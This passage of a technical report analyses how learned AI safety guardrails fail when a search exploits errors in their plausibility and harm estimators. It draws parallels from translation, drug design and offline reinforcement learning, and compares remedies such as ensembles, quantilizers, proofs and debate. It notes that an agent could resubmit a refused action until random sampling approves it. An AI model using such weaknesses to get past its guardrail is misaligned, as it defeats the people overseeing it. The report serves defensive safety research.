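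For more than half of the sentences, the network's most probable translation was blank. This was true of almost all sentences with more than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). The ordinary search produced good translations only because it failed to find these blanks. Three other networks had the same problem, although a larger and more accurate one gave blanks for only 25.8% of sentences.

In machine translation, more search improved the results up to a point and then made them worse, much as it did in the experiments with reward models. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that quality peaked when beam search kept 10 partial translations, and that the output became too short when it kept more.

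The blanks could be an estimation error, but even a perfect estimator can produce them. Suppose that one in 1,000 training examples has a blank translation by mistake. A network that describes these data perfectly gives a blank a probability of 0.001. If a good translation has 20 words, and the network gives each a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008, which is lower than the blank's. Stahlberg and Byrne mention noisy training data as one of several explanations, and also cite work that attributes the blanks to how these networks learn to predict one word at a time.

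Banning blank translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required every translation to be longer than a quarter of the original sentence, many of the most probable ones were only slightly longer than that.

A common correction divides the logarithm of a translation's probability by its length. Stahlberg and Byrne tested it with exact search on only 48.3% of the sentences, because the rest took too long to compute. The correction raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, about the same as beam search with the correction but below beam search without it (37.0). When they instead gave exact search the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9. Most of the damage therefore came from one shared bias about length, and exact search was slightly better than beam search when it had the correct length.

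These networks are much weaker than current language models, so we can infer little about present systems from the percentages. The experiment still shows that a limited search can miss a serious error. A developer might test a guardrail with a small search and get sensible hypotheses, then give the search more computing power and get worse ones.

Length may matter for hypotheses too, if the guardrail compares partial explanations. A less specific statement is easier to satisfy. "Something in the kitchen will catch fire" is at least as probable as "the dishwasher's heating element will catch fire", because the second implies the first. A search for plausible and harmful statements could therefore favour vague warnings, even with perfect estimates. Complete hypotheses avoid this problem because each one describes everything, so one can't imply another.

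### Molecules that score well on one model

In drug design, a program can propose molecules, use a neural network to predict whether each would act on a chosen protein, and then change the molecules to raise the prediction. The search is for a benefit rather than a harm, but it can exploit the network's errors in the same way.

Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, looked for this effect by training three predictors. They split the data on known molecules into two halves, using one to train the predictor that guided the search and a control predictor, and the other to train a second control. If a molecule really has the features that make it active, all three predictors should tend to score it highly. If the search has exploited an error peculiar to the predictor that guided it, the controls should score the molecule lower.

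As the search progressed, the score it was maximising rose, while the control scores lagged and sometimes fell. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* reproduced this for three proteins and three search methods, with ten runs of each combination. A control trained on the same half of the data also gave lower scores, so some of the gap must come from differences between the trained networks rather than from the choice of data.

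Renz and colleagues suggested stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. *Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation* (2021), the preprint of the later paper, disputes their interpretation of the gap between the guiding and control scores, attributing it to problems with the predictors and not to the methods that generate the molecules. The researchers picked the 5% of molecules that the guiding predictor scored highest in a separate test set, which no search had altered. They report that these molecules already tended to resemble one half of the training data more closely than the other.

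This is a fair objection to blaming the generators, but picking the top 5% is also a search, so the optimizer's curse applies to it. A control with independent errors would give the chosen molecules lower scores on average. So the gap appears as soon as someone selects for high scores, and a longer search can widen it.

The experiment is useful for the guardrail because it shows how to detect errors without knowing the right answers. A developer could train a second plausibility estimator and a second harm estimator, then check whether they agree with the originals about the hypotheses the search returns. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained on similar data may share an error. In the drug experiments, all three scores were predictions, so none of them could establish that a molecule worked.

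### World models trained to be pessimistic

The case with the most similar mathematics comes from reinforcement learning. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded experience, without trying actions in the real environment. One approach trains a network to predict what each action would lead to, then lets the agent practise on those predictions. The agent often finds actions that seem to work well only because the network's predictions about them are wrong.

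Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, respond by making the learned world model pessimistic. In theory, their method considers every world model close enough to the best-fitting one on the recorded data, and evaluates the agent by its performance in the worst of them. This is very similar to the credible-set rule and has the same form of guarantee. As long as the true world is among the models, the agent will do at least as well in reality as in the worst model.

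Nobody can search all these models exactly, so RAMBO trains a single set of networks to do two things at once. It adjusts the world model $\hat T$ to make

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\bigl[\log \hat T\bigr] \;-\; \lambda V$$

as large as possible. The first term measures how well the model predicts the recorded data, and $V$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in the modelled world. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The product rule has much the same structure, since it maximises the log of a hypothesis's weight plus the log of its harm. RAMBO alternates between improving the agent and making the world less favourable to it.

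The main tests used three simulated robots, with four sets of recorded data for each. The benchmark puts scores for different tasks on a common scale, and the totals below are sums of the twelve scores.

| Method | Total score |
|---|---|
| RAMBO, with settings chosen by trying them in the real environment | 826.2 |
| RAMBO, with settings chosen from the recorded data alone | 785.5 |
| Best earlier method | 773.0 |
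| RAMBO without the pessimistic training | 694.4 |

Pessimism clearly helped overall, adding about 130 points. RAMBO's lead over earlier methods is less certain. For the top result, Rigter and colleagues tried three combinations of settings on each dataset and reported the best, which favours lucky runs as well as good settings. When the settings are chosen using only the recorded data, the lead falls to 12.5 points, well within the reported variation of about 40 points between runs.

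RAMBO did worse than most of its rivals when the recorded data included expert behaviour. It scored a total of 67.0 on six maze tasks, while a method that learned no world model scored 378.0. Rigter and colleagues suggest that methods with a learned world model may be too aggressive in these mazes and run into walls. On some datasets, RAMBO did best with $\lambda$ set to zero, which means no pessimism.

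The method's first term checks the world model only against the recorded data, so outside those data the pessimistic term dominates and the model can predict almost arbitrarily bad outcomes. This is partly intended, because it keeps the agent close to situations the data cover. But a guardrail with the same freedom could raise false alarms by predicting disaster from any unfamiliar action, however harmless.

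The results don't show how often this happened. The score measures how well the robot moved, and the robot could move well even if the pessimistic model was wrong about most of the actions it discouraged. An agent that avoids a harmless action can often find another that works almost as well, but when a guardrail blocks a harmless action, the user may get nothing.

More recent work disagrees about how much pessimism is useful. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues for averaging over plausible worlds instead of preparing for the worst one. It proves that averaging leads to better decisions in some cases, especially when data are scarce or cover different situations from those the best policy would meet. The exploding bandit also gave some support to averaging. But the paper's proof constructs examples without showing that they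 are typical, and it compares average reward, which may barely reflect a rare disaster.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that a pessimistic correction improves the choice among many candidate answers, and that the advantage grows with the number of candidates. The correction lowers scores that a search would otherwise inflate. In a guardrail that searches for harm, however, pessimism and search both push the estimated harm upwards.

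The five cases differ in which parts of the guardrail's search they reproduce and in what the researchers could use to check the result.

| Field | In place of plausibility | In place of harm | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Probability under a learned traffic model | Closeness to a collision with the planner's car | Running the actual planner, with a second search for an escape |
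| Engineering reliability | A known distribution of inputs | Failure according to the surrogate | Running the true model near the failure boundary |
| Machine translation | The network's probability for a translation | Nothing, since the search maximised probability alone | Comparison with human translations |
| Molecule design | Nothing in the predictor's score | Predicted activity, a benefit | Predictors trained separately |
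| Offline reinforcement learning | Fit to the recorded data | Low expected reward in the learned world | The agent's score in the real environment |

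## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

In most of these fields, researchers exposed the errors by comparing the search's results with something the search had not used, such as the real planner or a second predictor. A guardrail's designers could add similar checks, leave more room for error, retrain the networks, search less hard or demand proof. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on the full search with learned estimators. Support for each comes from theorems, experiments on related problems and calculations with invented examples like those above.

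### Wider margins

A designer can allow for an assumed amount of error in the networks. For the plausibility estimator, this means lowering $\alpha$. By the error-corrected bound, dividing $\alpha$ by $e^u$ keeps the true hypothesis in the credible set even if the network underestimates that hypothesis's weight by $u$ nats.

But a lower $\alpha$ also lets other hypotheses in. If the leading hypothesis has weight $w_1$, the size limit derived earlier from the 2024 proof by Bengio and colleagues means that the number of members $N$ satisfies

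$$N \;\le\; 1 + \frac{\log(1/w_1)}{\log\bigl(1/(1-\alpha)\bigr)}.$$

With a leading weight of 0.5 and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the set has at most 7 members. A margin of 4 nats lowers $\alpha$ to about 0.0018 and raises the maximum size to 379. Once $\alpha$ is small, each further nat multiplies the maximum by about 2.7.

If the network has an independent 1% chance of grossly overrating each hypothesis's harm, a set of 7 hypotheses contains at least one such error about 7% of the time, and a set of 379 about 98% of the time. Very low values of $\alpha$ reduce performance even without estimation errors, as the exploding bandit showed.

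Larger errors require a wider margin, and they also make it easier for absurd hypotheses to enter the set. In the dishwasher example with $\alpha$ at 0.01, one of the million odd hypotheses typically enters once the errors have a standard deviation of about 3.2 nats. If the designer adds a margin of two standard deviations, one typically enters once the standard deviation reaches about 2.2 nats.

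The harm estimate can have a margin too. Bengio and colleagues (2026) show that if an estimate is within $\delta$ of the exact posterior, a guardrail can apply a threshold reliably by leaving a margin of $\delta$. With a threshold of 10% and an error of up to 3 percentage points, it would allow an action only if the estimated risk was below 7%. With a threshold of 1% and the same error, it could never allow any action. The worst harms call for the lowest thresholds, so the estimator has to be most accurate on the harms for which it has the fewest examples.

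A fixed margin is wasteful because it penalises familiar questions as much as strange ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as future work, training an explicit estimator of the error in the predicted risk so that the threshold can adapt conservatively, but they have not designed or tested one.

A threshold that adapts in this way would fall as the estimated error rose. This could catch some hazards whose harm the network underestimates, but it would not prevent false alarms, which are already above the threshold. If the search took the margin into account, it would also favour hypotheses whose error the new network overestimates, causing more unnecessary blocks.

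To reduce false alarms, the guardrail would have to discard hypotheses with large estimated errors. Suppose one in 10,000 hypotheses is grossly overrated, and the error estimator flags 99% of these. One in a million is then overrated without being flagged. A search through 10,000 candidates returns such a hypothesis about 1% of the time, compared with 63% without the error estimator, but a search through a million raises the chance to 63% again. The error estimator therefore allows a search a hundred times larger at the same risk, but an even larger search will find the error estimator's mistakes too.

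The guardrail could keep the error estimator out of the search and apply it only to the winning hypothesis. A bad winner would then pass just 1% of the time, but the rest of the time the guardrail would have no hypothesis to report. If it tried more candidates until one passed, it would in effect be searching with the error estimator again.

### Checking the finalists

A guardrail could use its fast networks to shortlist hypotheses and a slower, more reliable method to score them. For some hypotheses, that method can be direct calculation. In the dishwasher example, the hypothesis of a permanent wiring fault assigns a probability to each of the 500 runs without a fire, so the guardrail can multiply these probabilities and replace the network's weight of 0.07 with one of about a billionth. If the hypothesis is a computer program, the guardrail can also calculate its prior from its length.

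In 2024 Bengio and colleagues noted that MCMC can complement amortized inference. For instance, a chain could start from hypotheses the network has shortlisted and compare them with their neighbours using exact ratios, so it would not have to move between distant hypotheses.

Simulation can check the harm estimate, and a few runs are enough to expose a gross error. If a worn door seal really caused a flood with probability 0.6, the chance of five simulated nights without a flood would be about 1%. Confirming that a risk is small takes many more runs. A developer would need about 3,000 simulated nights without a flood to be 95% confident that the probability is below 0.001.

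The shortlist has to be long enough to include the real hazard. The table shows how many hypotheses it needs to include the loose drain hose 99% of the time, when the errors on the million odd hypotheses have standard deviation $s$. Each check takes a minute.

| Error $s$ (nats) | Finalists needed | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | 17 minutes |
| 5 | about 340 | nearly 6 hours |
| 6 | about 2,200 | about 37 hours |

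An agent can perhaps wait the 17 minutes for permission to run a dishwasher. Checks can run in parallel, and a calculation may take far less than a minute, but a human expert would take longer.

The evidence from other fields is favourable when the fast model is already good, as it was with the best engineering surrogates.

Rescoring can recover a hazard that false hypotheses pushed out of the credible set, as when two of them displaced one, but only if the search proposed that hazard in the first place. Rescoring cuts the false hypotheses' weights, so the hazard's share of the running total rises and it returns to the set. For this to happen, the designer must reapply the credible-set rule to all the proposed hypotheses. A guardrail that instead allows the action when the hypotheses it first selected fail the check would still miss the hazard.

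The shortlisted hypotheses all have high scores, so the check mostly corrects overestimates. If the network scores a real hazard too low, the hazard doesn't reach the shortlist and nobody discovers the mistake. A developer could reduce this problem by also checking a random sample of the hypotheses that were not shortlisted.

Direct calculation cannot settle a dispute about priors, such as the one over the intruder, and it is often impossible for hypotheses stated in ordinary language. In those cases, the slower method would have to be another network, which might make the same mistakes as the first.

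### Several networks instead of one

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task. If each network has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two on the same hypothesis have correlation $\rho$, the average of $K$ networks has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

Adding networks shrinks only the second term. The table applies the formula to the dishwasher example, assuming errors of 4 nats in each network and a search through all the odd hypotheses. Under these assumptions, a single network raises a false alarm 99.98% of the time.

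| Correlation between networks | False alarms with 5 networks | With unlimited networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically none | none |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.06% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 54% |

Averaging five networks works very well if they share half of their error variance, but poorly if they share four fifths of it. When half is shared (a correlation of 0.5), the standard deviation falls from 4 nats to 3.1. A margin of two standard deviations then shrinks from 8 nats to 6.2, and $\alpha$ can be about six times as large. Averaging also reduces underestimates.

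Experiments with reward models suggest that correlation between the errors of ensemble members matters in practice. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce the damage from optimizing too hard against a learned reward. Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, because all the members can make the same kind of mistake. Their ensembles worked better when the members differed in pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, than when they differed only in the short final stage. Sharing one pretrained model among the members is cheaper, but makes shared errors more likely.

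Averaging plausibility estimators also did not always correct the overconfidence that Hermans and colleagues measured. But the attacks that Gloeckler and colleagues found seemed mostly to exploit errors specific to a single network, and averaging should help against such errors.

A search that can follow the gradient of the whole ensemble is harder to stop. In the earlier linear model, many tiny errors in the coefficients added up to 5 nats. If these errors are random and independent between networks, averaging five networks cuts the total to about 2.2 nats, and cutting it to 0.5 would take a hundred.

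Designers could also combine the networks more cautiously than by averaging, but they could easily choose the wrong kind of caution. Coste and colleagues tested a method that assigns each answer its lowest score in the ensemble. This suits reward models, because underrating a good answer usually only leads to a slightly worse one. If a guardrail used the lowest of five weights, it would underrate the true hypothesis by 1.16 standard deviations on average when the errors are independent. With a standard deviation of 4 nats, that divides the weight by about 100, which could easily hide a real hazard.

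Using the highest harm estimate from five networks protects against underestimates but causes more false alarms. If each network has an independent 1% chance of grossly overestimating the harm of any given hypothesis, the chance of a false alarm among seven hypotheses rises from 7% with one network to 30% with five. It may be better to run a slower check when the networks disagree. Most of the checking effort would then go to doubtful cases, but errors that all the networks share would not trigger a check.

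### Training on the errors

Developers can also use the search to improve the networks. They run it, use a slower method to check the hypotheses it selects, add the corrected scores to the training data, and train again. This targets the errors that most affect the search's results, which random testing would rarely find.

The number of rounds depends on how well each correction generalises. At an error of 5 nats, about 290 of the odd hypotheses outrank the drain hose. Correcting them one at a time takes about 290 rounds, but only about 34 if each round also fixes a tenth of those that remain. Retraining may create new errors, so the developer should repeat the search after the last round rather than assume that many fixes have made the network safe.

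The corrected examples need to include warnings that turned out to be justified. Otherwise the network may learn that anything resembling a warning is implausible, as in the earlier case where it learned from dismissed leak alarms to underrate a real one. Since checks on the hypotheses the search selects will mostly turn up false alarms, developers may have to look for justified warnings elsewhere, such as in accident reports.

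This kind of training could also conflict with part of LawZero's safety argument. Bengio and colleagues want the training questions to give enough weight to safety, but they also require the mix of questions to stay the same when equally probable futures are swapped, so that training doesn't favour some outcomes over others. If developers kept adding whatever a search for harm returned, the mix might end up with more questions about harmful futures than about equally probable harmless ones. Checking the answers only against fixed data would at least prevent events after deployment from directly influencing training.

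*Conservative objective models*, which Brandon Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021 for design problems, avoid the need to check each result. During training, a search looks for inputs with high predicted scores, and a penalty pushes those scores down. If $f(x)$ is the network's score for input $x$ and $y$ is the correct score in the training data, the network minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\bigl[(f(x)-y)^2\bigr] + \lambda\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{search}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[f(x)]\Bigr),$$

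where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term keeps the network accurate on the data. The second lowers the scores of inputs that the search returns and raises those of inputs in the data.

Suppose the network can set each score separately, and the search returns input $x$ with a fixed probability $p_{\text{search}}(x)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the score that training settles on:

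$$f(x) = y - \lambda\left(\frac{p_{\text{search}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)} - 1\right).$$

An input that is equally common in the search results and the data keeps its correct score. If the search returns an input that never appears in the data, its score can fall without limit, so the hypothesis of an intruder who rewires dishwashers could end up with a very low score.

But the formula also lowers the scores of real hazards. Suppose a hazard makes up 1% of the training data and 5% of what the search returns, as one would expect from a search that is good at finding hazards. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 nats, training lowers the hazard's log score by 2 nats. In the earlier example where a benign rival competed with a real hazard, an error of only 1.2 nats made the product rule miss the hazard. Training would lower the score of a hazard absent from the data even further.

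Conservative objective models tend to underrate unfamiliar inputs, which is usually acceptable in a design problem. If the model underrates an unfamiliar molecule, chemists make a more familiar one and lose a possible improvement. But if a guardrail underrates an unfamiliar hazard, it lets a dangerous action through. These models may still be useful for choosing which hypotheses to check first, but their scores should not determine whether an action goes ahead.

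### Searching less hard

Since false alarms become more common as the search gets stronger, a designer might choose a weaker search. One way is to draw hypotheses at random and give better odds to higher scores. If $\hat w$ and $\hat h$ are the estimated weight and harm, the search can draw each hypothesis with a probability proportional to

$$\bigl(\hat w(\tau)\,\hat h(\tau)\bigr)^{1/T}.$$

The number $T$ is called the temperature. When $T$ is near zero, the search almost always returns the highest-scoring hypothesis, and at higher temperatures it chooses more evenly among the hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that sampling at a low or gradually falling temperature could be an efficient way to find a cautious hypothesis.

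Raising the temperature is a poor defence in the dishwasher example. When the errors have a standard deviation of 4 nats, about 99% of draws at a temperature of 1 are odd hypotheses, which is hardly better than taking the strict maximum. When the standard deviation is 2 nats, the strict maximum returns the drain hose almost every time, but about 20% of draws are odd hypotheses at a temperature of 1, and more than 99% are at a temperature of 2. A high temperature shrinks the differences between scores, so sampling favours the odd hypotheses, which outnumber the hose by a million to one.

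The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizing, avoids this problem by starting from a distribution that the designer trusts. It keeps the highest-scoring candidates that together make up a fraction $q$ of that distribution's probability, then draws one at random in proportion to its original probability. If $q$ is 0.01, it draws from the top 1%.

Its guarantee has a short proof. Keeping a fraction $q$ of the distribution and rescaling it to sum to one multiplies any candidate's probability by at most $1/q$. So for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

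$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[c].$$

Let the cost be 1 if the chosen hypothesis is one of the odd ones and 0 otherwise. Under the exact posterior, the odd hypotheses together have a weight of about 0.2%. If the quantilizer could start from that distribution, it would return an odd hypothesis at most about 2% of the time with $q$ at 0.1, and at most about 20% with $q$ at 0.01. These limits hold however badly the networks overrate the odd hypotheses.

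In practice, the exact posterior is not available. If the quantilizer starts from a sampler with the same faulty weights, in which the odd group holds 86% of the weight, the bound is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. The designer could instead start from a collection of past accidents and near misses in similar settings. That would exclude most absurd stories, but it would also exclude any hazard that nobody has seen before.

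A quantilizer offers no better odds than picking the best of a limited number of random candidates. The probability that the best of 100 draws from the trusted distribution is overrated is at most 100 times the fraction of overrated candidates in that distribution, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has the same limit. The quantilizer's advantage is that it rules out searches that follow gradients or learn what to propose, which have no such limit.

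A weaker search can also reduce safety, because the same inequality limits how often it finds real hazards as well as errors. It reduces false alarms partly by being less likely to find anything rare. Suppose a real hazard has a probability of 0.001 under the trusted distribution. With $q$ at 0.01, a single draw finds it at most 10% of the time. Twenty draws can raise this to 88%, but if overrated hypotheses have a probability of 0.0001, the same twenty draws can return at least one of them up to 18% of the time.

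Random draws also give an agent a reason to resubmit a refused action. If the guardrail finds the hazard in 88% of searches, an agent that submits the same action ten times has about a 73% chance of getting it approved at least once. To prevent this, the guardrail would have to keep a record of refused actions and detect reworded versions of them.

### Asking for proof

The remedies so far make errors rarer or harder to find, but a proof can rule out a kind of error for every input, including those a search picks. Because a model's average accuracy guarantees nothing about any particular input, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Self-Proving models*. These models give an answer and then prove it to a verification algorithm in an interactive proof, an exchange of questions and replies.

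For inputs drawn from a given distribution, a Self-Proving model has a high probability of giving a correct answer and proving it to a verifier. The verifier is *sound*, which means that for every input, a wrong answer has at most a small chance of passing, whichever model produced it. Searching for inputs that fool the model can therefore make the model fail more often, but it cannot make the verifier accept many wrong answers.

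A classic check on matrix multiplication shows why searching doesn't help much against a sound verifier. Someone claims that the product of two large matrices $A$ and $B$ is $C$. The verifier picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and tests whether $A(Br) = Cr$, which takes much less computation than multiplying $A$ and $B$. Each test exposes any false claim with probability at least one half, so after 40 tests with fresh random vectors, a false claim passes with probability below one in a trillion.

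Even a search that submitted a million false claims would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting any accepted. If it submitted a billion, ten more tests per claim would keep the chance below one in a million. The number of tests needed per claim therefore grows only with the logarithm of the size of the search. A learned estimator has no similar protection, because its errors persist until somebody finds them.

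Few of the questions a guardrail depends on have answers that can be proved. A verifier could confirm that a hypothesis gives the data a certain probability, or that a simulation produced 600 floods in 1,000 nights, but not that the simulation resembles the actual kitchen. Even a hypothesis's posterior weight is hard to verify, because it depends on a sum over all hypotheses. Some enormous sums can be checked without adding them up, but the prover still needs the correct total.

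Designers must also decide what the guardrail does when a proof is missing. The model succeeds only on most inputs from the given distribution, so it may fail to produce a proof for an unusual hazard. If the guardrail ignores warnings without a proof, it will miss that hazard. Requiring a proof that the action is safe would avoid this mistake, but the model would then have to prove that no credible hypothesis predicts serious harm, which is much harder than proving that one does.

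Debate is meant for questions too complicated for a verifier to check directly. In the basic recursive version, one debater splits a question into simpler ones and answers each. The opponent picks an answer to dispute, and the process repeats until the remaining question is simple enough to judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses a weakness of this method called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater may be able to produce an argument with a single wrong step that neither debater can feasibly locate.

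For example, suppose a debater falsely claims that a huge number is prime. The debater could divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding it may require factoring the number, which could be impossible in practice. If only one range contains a factor, an opponent who guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it.

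In prover-estimator debate, the opponent, called the estimator, gives each statement a probability of being true instead of having to point to the false one. In this example, it could give each statement 0.999. If no feasible calculation can tell the false statement from the true ones, the prover can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong. In an idealised model of the problem with $q$ statements, a prover that obfuscates again in the next round leaves the estimator's probability off by at most $1/q^2$, or one in a million here.

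The theorem is that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, under a stability assumption. Roughly, the answer to the main question must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities assigned to the smaller questions. Many safety arguments may violate this assumption. If a plant is safe only when all of its 1,000 valves hold, and the valves fail independently, lowering each valve's probability of holding from 1 to 0.999 lowers the plant's probability of being safe from 1 to 0.37. The theorem also proves only that winning strategies exist, and training would still have to produce networks that use them.

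LawZero's generator and estimator already resemble this pair of debaters, and Fornasiere and colleagues cite both approaches as earlier uses of proof systems in AI safety. More recent work aims to reduce the computation that proofs require. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) covers doubly efficient interactive proofs, in which the prover does little more work than the original calculation requires and the verifier does far less.

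### What each remedy reduces

Few of the remedies reduce both kinds of error, and those few depend on conditions a designer would have to check. Combining remedies could address some of these limitations. For example, an ensemble could shortlist hypotheses, direct calculation could check them, and a modest margin could allow for the remaining errors.

| Remedy | Reduces false alarms? | Reduces missed hazards? | Main cost |
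|---|---|---|---|
| Wider margins | No, raises them | Yes, up to the size of the margin | Blocks many harmless actions |
| Checking the finalists | Yes | Only hazards that false hypotheses had displaced | Time while the agent waits |
| Averaging an ensemble | Yes, unless the networks share errors | Partly, under the same condition | Training and running several networks |
| Training on checked errors | Yes, for errors like those found | Only if the examples include justified warnings | Repeated searching, checking and retraining |
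| Conservative objective models | Yes | No, raises them | Lower scores for unfamiliar hazards |
| Quantilizers | Yes, with a trustworthy starting distribution | No, raises them for rare hazards | Less chance of finding anything unusual |
| Proofs with a sound verifier | Yes, for claims that can be proved | Only if the guardrail demands proof of safety | Few of the important claims can be proved |
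| Prover-estimator debate | Possibly, under the stability assumption | Possibly, if someone raises the hazard | Training two capable debaters |
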